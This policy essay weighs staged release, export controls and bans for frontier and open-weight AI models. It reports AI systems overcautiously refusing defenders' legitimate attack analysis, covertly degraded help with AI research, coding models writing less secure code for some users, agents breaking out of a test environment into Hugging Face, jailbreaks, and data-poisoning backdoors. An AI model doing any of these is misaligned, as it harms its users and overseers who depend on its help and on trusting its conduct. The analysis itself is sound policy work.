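*Existing risk and defences.* Skilled groups already do this without the model, and older open-weight models help them with easier flaws. Anthropic estimates that all cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year. Hospitals can protect themselves with software updates, backups and staff who watch for intruders, though a small hospital may have little of any of these.

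Suppose that criminals with unrestricted use of the model would do an extra $100 million of damage a month, about a quarter of 1% of the total. An open release would give them the model six months early. Other choices would give them less access, depending on how well the filters work and how likely the weights are to leak. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Choice | Assumption | Expected extra damage in six months |
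|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Criminals have the full model from the first day | $600 million |
| Hosted access | Filters prevent 95% of the damage | $30 million |
| Selected partners | 10% chance that the weights leak after three months | $30 million |
| Internal use only | 2% chance that somebody steals the weights after three months | $6 million |

Internal use ranks best in the table only because the table doesn't count the damage that defenders would prevent. If the partners' repairs prevent a fifth of the damage in the year after open-weight models catch up, they save $240 million, far more than the expected cost of a leak. An open release would help many more defenders, but to do as well overall, it would have to prevent about two-thirds of that year's damage.

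That looks unlikely for a model of this kind, because finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Giving a flaw-finding tool to another 100,000 people does not add maintainers to fix what they find. But wider access would help the owners of private software that no Glasswing member uses, and models can increasingly write the repairs too.

Nobody knows whether $100 million is close to the truth. The figure of two-thirds doesn't depend on it, because all the amounts would rise or fall in proportion, but it does depend heavily on the lag. With a lag of three months and the other assumptions unchanged, an open release would have to prevent only 45% of the following year's damage to match the partner programme. With a lag of a year, even preventing all of it would not be enough. A developer should also consider closed rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview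 with some of the same abilities, so part of Anthropic's six months depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

The procedure becomes less reliable with repeated use because each release becomes part of the existing risk against which the next is judged. If every month some developer published a model 5% more useful to criminals than the best one already available, each release could pass as a small addition, yet after a year the criminals' best model would be about 80% more useful. A mild version of this happened with GPT-2. Readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model 6.07 out of 10, the next model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A developer can guard against this problem by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best model available two years earlier.

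### What six months can achieve

Anthropic published totals for Glasswing on 6 October, one day short of six months after the launch, so they are a fair measure of what a six-month delay achieves. Partners found about 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 or so in open-source software. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, enough to repair about 7% of the flaws if each patch fixes one. The partner figures came from only 33 organisations, so the true totals are probably much higher, but we don't know whether the share repaired was higher too.

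How quickly flaws were fixed depended mostly on who owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they were already short of time. In May, Anthropic said that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws that the company had reported in open-source software by 22 May, when it knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087, of which 629 had patches (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers were fixing about three a day while receiving about 21. At that pace, the 4,458 unpatched reports would take nearly four years to clear even if no more arrived. The real figure should be lower, because maintainers will decide that some reports need no repair and may fix others without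 announcing it.

| Job | How long it seems to take | Feasible in six months? |
|---|---|---|
| A company repairs flaws in its own product | Weeks | Mostly |
| Volunteers clear the reports they already have | Up to four years at the recent pace | No |
| Users install the repairs | Days for a browser, sometimes years for hospital or factory equipment | In part |
| The developer builds filters for a public version | Two months for Fable 5 | Yes, with many false alarms |

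The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed with the results. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It counted 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience in November.

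Some of this criticism is unfair. The figure of 217 includes only fixes marked in the public ledger, while Anthropic counted 629. Most of the 37,966 were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had seen. VulnCheck also left out the much larger number of flaws that partners found in their own products. The small number of attacks on the published flaws could even be a sign of success, if the flaws were fixed first.

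VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anyone planning a six-month delay should probably shift some of the budget from finding flaws to paying people to check and repair them.

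### How restriction goes wrong

The standard example of a leak is Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then people were passing the files around directly. Within weeks a programmer had got the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta gave up on restricting access and published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

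Meta made the mistake of giving approved researchers the model's weights. Once they had them, Meta could no more monitor or withdraw the model than if it had published it. Glasswing members use Mythos through servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. If a careless member lost a password, Anthropic could cancel it. The weights could still leak through theft or a dishonest employee. The 10% leak risk assumed in the example above would be much too low for a scheme like Meta's and is perhaps too high for one like Anthropic's.

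*Failed safeguards.* Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the filters on nearly any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the US government forced Fable and Mythos offline because of a narrower jailbreak. Since Anthropic cannot rule out jailbreaks, it aims to make universal ones slow and expensive enough to catch in time. This is reasonable for a hosted model because, in the example, a complete failure of the filters for two weeks would cost nearly $50 million, much less than the $600 million from an open release. In July Anthropic (2026) called for a shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which the company and the government had lacked in June.

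Releasing a model only to chosen partners can be unfair, because it gives them an advantage over their competitors. The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large American companies, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. They also run much of the software that everyone else depends on, so any sensible list would have included them. But a smaller security firm outside the programme had to compete for months against rivals with a much better tool. The October tiers are fairer because applicants can read the criteria. The top tier remains a problem for foreign applicants, since a power grid operator in Brazil or India needs a review that involves the US government. Developers could reduce the unfairness by giving reasons for refusals and letting an outside body hear complaints.

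Limiting who can use a model reduces outside scrutiny, because nearly all the evidence about its dangers and benefits then comes from the company that sells it. Academics who doubted OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 could not test the full model for nine months. Even a publicly released model can have limits that users don't know about. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers complaints that Fable 5 gave worse help with AI research without telling users, a practice that Anthropic then reversed.

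Anthropic's ledger of software flaws is a partial remedy. For each finding, the company publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered the finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also reports that three of its totals fell in November because many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates. VulnCheck based much of its criticism on this ledger. Outsiders have no similar record of the attacks that restricting Mythos is supposed to have prevented.

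## Deciding whether the law should restrict open-weight models

American law lets developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, however capable the model is, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Lawmakers could leave the law as it is or add one of four kinds of restriction. Most of these would not affect copies that people already have.

| Option | Whom it reaches | Copies already downloaded |
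|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Nobody in particular; laws against hacking and fraud still apply to users | Stay in use |
| Required testing before publication | Domestic developers, and perhaps foreign ones that do business in the country | Stay in use |
| Ban on publishing models above a capability level | The same developers, plus websites that host the files | Stay in use, unless the law also bans possession |
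| Limits on government purchasing | Agencies, their contractors and perhaps power or water companies | These organisations must find and stop using theirs |
| Export controls | People who send controlled weights, chips or services abroad | Stay in use |

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* comes close to recommending no special rule, since it argues that officials should pursue harmful conduct and not regulate the code. This approach works for fraud, where police can sometimes catch the criminal and a court can order repayment, but it works badly for an engineered pandemic.

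Requiring tests is hard to separate from banning models above a capability level. If developers may still publish models that fail, the test only warns people. Forbidding them to publish those models is a ban, and the test determines which models it covers. Lawmakers could avoid testing by banning models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but that would work badly because the threshold could easily be too high. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, the most heavily trained Chinese models had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. A ban at 10^26, the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, would have missed all of them.

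Governments can control the websites that host models more easily than the people who copy them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, is an American company and would have to obey a court order. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and people can share files directly, as they did with LLaMA. A ban would also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one improved by an American start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

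### The dispute of July 2026

The question became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

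On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta and 23 other companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking Washington not to prohibit open weights. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, among them Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use on their own models, from unlawful copying.

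Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In a statement written by Amodei on 27 July, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing them. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to be among those businesses. He would rather restrict chips, punish large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

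Despite the missing signature, both sides reject a ban on all open-weight models, but they differ on mandatory testing. Anthropic's policy could keep the most capable open-weight models off the market if models that fail a test may not be published, but the statement leaves open what happens after a failure. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's cooperation.

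Everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that cheap open ones undercut. OpenAI and Google signed the letter but keep their best models closed.

### What a restriction would gain and cost

The main arguments for restricting open-weight models are that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove a model's safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The publisher of an open-weight model would probably never have learned of such use.

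Some developers also put little effort into safeguards to begin with. When the federal testing center, CAISI, examined DeepSeek's models in 2025, the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. The gap reflects DeepSeek's choices as well as its openness. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss matched or beat every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider tricks a model into working against its user. That kind of protection is worth having in an open model because honest users have no reason to remove it.

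Competition is the best-documented benefit of open weights. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so rival hosts push the price down towards the cost of computing. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In a survey that the start-up investor Y Combinator cited in July, nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. Restricting only the most dangerous models would not affect most of this business, at least at first. The conflict between safety and competition becomes serious if the models capable enough to attract customers can also hack into banks.

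Privacy is another reason to allow open weights, because a clinic can run an open-weight model in-house and keep its patients' records there. But clinics rarely need a frontier model for this, so a law that restricted only models above a high capability threshold would have little effect on them.

Outside research is harder to replace. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, CAISI could run the models without DeepSeek's servers and confirm that they still repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the American government. A company that hosts a model can offer researchers similar access, but it decides who gets access and can withdraw it.

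The most disputed benefit of open-weight models is defence against cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses this case to argue that the greater danger is a government that favours one kind of model over another. Cato wrongly blames Claude for the attack, but this error does not affect the point about defence.

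The incident shows that a hosted model can fail a defender in an emergency, but the defender may not have needed public weights. A verification programme like the one Anthropic opened in October might have given Hugging Face the same help if the company had enrolled before the attack. Amodei also disputes the general claim that broad access favours defenders, and worries that in biology it will favour attackers.

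Finally, an American restriction would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries global leadership in them. This objection is close to decisive for models that Chinese developers can already match. It is weaker for a model well ahead of anything in China, because withholding its weights would still delay the release of an open equivalent by some months, given how far open-weight models usually lag.

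### What a purchasing ban can reach

Some members of Congress want to start with what the government buys. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to the telecommunications equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American carriers. Intelligence overseers in Congress warned about the equipment in 2012, but the carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

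The report makes 12 recommendations, including that agencies and federal contractors stop using Chinese models and that operators of critical infrastructure remove them from sensitive functions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the recommendations would also bar spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. An order made public in October already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The chairmen also accept that customers lack a competitive American alternative. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they propose a national initiative with public computing power, shared tests and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

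A purchasing ban is easy to defend as a way to protect the government from the model, but it doesn't protect the public from other people who use it. Research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a hidden backdoor in a language model. A buyer has no reliable way to rule one out. The Manhattan Institute notes that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. Even so, a government can reasonably refuse to take that chance with a power grid, just as it might refuse a supplier it could not inspect.

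Enforcement would be harder because developers can adapt and rename a model without disclosing where it came from. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a contractor's programmers could have used a Chinese model without knowing it. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Replacing a model can take months, though this is still easier than replacing equipment on radio towers across rural America.

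The chairmen also make the broader claim that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a report from an unnamed American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. This claim deserves more caution, because five months is within the range that independent testers had already measured, so the example shows less of a change than it seems to. The example is still alarming, because Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to the public.

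### How export rules treat published weights

American export rules mostly don't apply to what is already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Weights that anyone may download and pass on seem to qualify. If so, an American could send a copy to a colleague in Beijing without an export licence. It is less certain that weights qualify if their own licence limits redistribution.

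The same regulation has exceptions, including one for certain encryption software and one from 2020 for files that let a machine make gun parts, even if somebody has posted them online. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. That would give Americans a reason not to post new weights, but it could not remove files from computers in other countries. Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat a restriction on open release as a prior restraint imposed by an agency, so the rule would need the safeguards that courts require of licences.

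The government has so far chosen not to restrict open weights. Its short-lived January 2025 rule on closed-model weights exempted open ones. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to equal the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed some closed models from control. This second exemption was sensible because there is little point in restricting a model's weights when equally good ones are freely available.

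Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, draws the general conclusion that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Several points of control remain before publication or alongside it:

| Point of control | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Refuse export licences | Smuggling and Chinese production |
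| Rented chips abroad | Restrict remote access, as a Commerce Department rule announced in November is meant to do | Many data centres are outside the United States |
| Closed weights | Require a licence to send them abroad | Theft |
| Answers from hosted models | Punish large-scale distillation | Fraudulent accounts are hard to recognise |
| Chips for running a model | Make cloud companies check large customers | Smaller models run on hardware that people own |

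The last of these matters more as open-weight models grow. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of at least 25 H100s. Those chips would cost about $750,000 to buy but only $75 an hour to rent, so most people who want to run such a model will rent from a cloud company. Checks on customers might deter a small criminal group, but they would not stop a government or anyone satisfied with a smaller model.

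Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, does not necessarily stop Americans from using its models. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model in July. Downloading a free file from a company is not obviously an export to it. SiliconANGLE reports that the department considered listing several Chinese laboratories, and that this would have effectively cut American businesses off from their models, but Zhipu's example suggests otherwise.

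### China's own doubts about open weights

The argument that foreign models will always be available depends on what the Chinese government decides. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi went on to demand security and controllability. Webster argues that the government has not settled how to balance these demands with openness, although some observers took Xi's call as a firm commitment.

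Releasing open-weight models has served China well. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world, attracts investors and talent, and undercuts expensive American services. It also suits companies that are short of chips, since users who run a model themselves don't need Moonshot's or DeepSeek's servers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the state already watches the online platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. He thinks it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could end it.

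Earlier in July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the meeting (CNAS, 2026).

On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core methods of a large model that met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold, and none had passed the compute threshold. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because organisations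 rank models differently.

The ministry gave security reasons, including the danger that someone might use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Yet the draft would restrict open models only lightly. It doesn't cover anything already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences. Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using hosted services. The consultation ran until 15 November. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies.

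In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated China's draft AI export rules as a possible shift away from the country's long-standing support for open models. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* more accurately describes rules that change little for exporters now but would give Beijing the power to slow or stop future releases. The exemption for public weights even gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

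If China stopped publishing its best models, an American restriction on open-weight models would do much more to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. It would also do more damage, because start-ups and universities would lose their main alternative to the few suppliers of closed models.

### Filtering the training data

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several degrees of openness, with a risk assessment to decide which one a model gets. This will help only if developers have ways to make some powerful models safe enough to publish. One way is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning.

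For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small AI model to classify most of those. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but far worse on questions about dangerous biology.

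The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. These models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and received safeguards afterwards. But a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit.

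Filtering should take an even smaller share of the compute used to develop larger models. The compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while the compute needed for training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model.

The protection may not hold for larger models or against stronger attacks. By the usual formula, these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, and the largest Chinese models took nearly 900 times as many. A larger model can learn more from the few documents that a filter misses and may work out missing facts from ordinary biology. The attack was also small. Its 300 million tokens of fine-tuning would cost under $30 at the prices used earlier, and a state or a well-funded group could try much harder.

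The method would also work less well against cyberattacks. A developer can remove papers on a few biological viruses and still sell a useful model, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing it. Amodei mentions newer research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might separate risky abilities more cleanly, though he calls it only promising.

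### Testing the worst case

The larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or $6.3 million at $3 an hour. Before releasing the model, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and well-equipped attacker could make it, instead of testing how it behaved as released. They trained one copy to do as well as possible on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

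Even then, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for "High" risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

A reviewer can test an altered version of an open-weight model, which answers the complaint that government reviews of such models are pointless because users can alter them. Tech Brew gives this complaint as one likely reason the White House left open-weight models out of its testing framework. Tech Policy Press argues that the government's risk review should include them. Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for hosted ones because publication is permanent.

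The same procedure can be used to test larger models, but the reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't apply to them. Two days after gpt-oss came out, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, as a precaution, treated its reasoning version as High risk in biology. An open-weight model of that ability could not have passed the same comparison. A test on release day also sets only a lower limit on the danger, because attackers may have better tools, more data or cleverer methods two years later. Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases.

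### Exchanging open releases for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving leading American companies the antitrust *safe harbour* they want, a legal guarantee that they may cooperate against theft and distillation without facing claims of collusion. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had used tests like these to clear each one. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

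This is more attractive than a ban because it would give users of Chinese models something to switch to. But the published models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and weak enough not to reveal the companies' secrets. The institute thinks a range of models could meet all three conditions, "even if it is narrow".

Chinese progress is likely to make it narrower. If Zhipu's free model is already about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, an American model that attracts the same programmers may have to be nearly as dangerous. Evaluators would then have to either reject it or approve it on the grounds that people can already download something similar. Companies might also refuse the bargain if they expected to lose more by publishing a strong model than they gained by cooperating.

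Congress could pay for open models directly instead. The chairmen's national initiative would partly do this, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. With public funding, companies would not have to give away their own products, but the government would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish.
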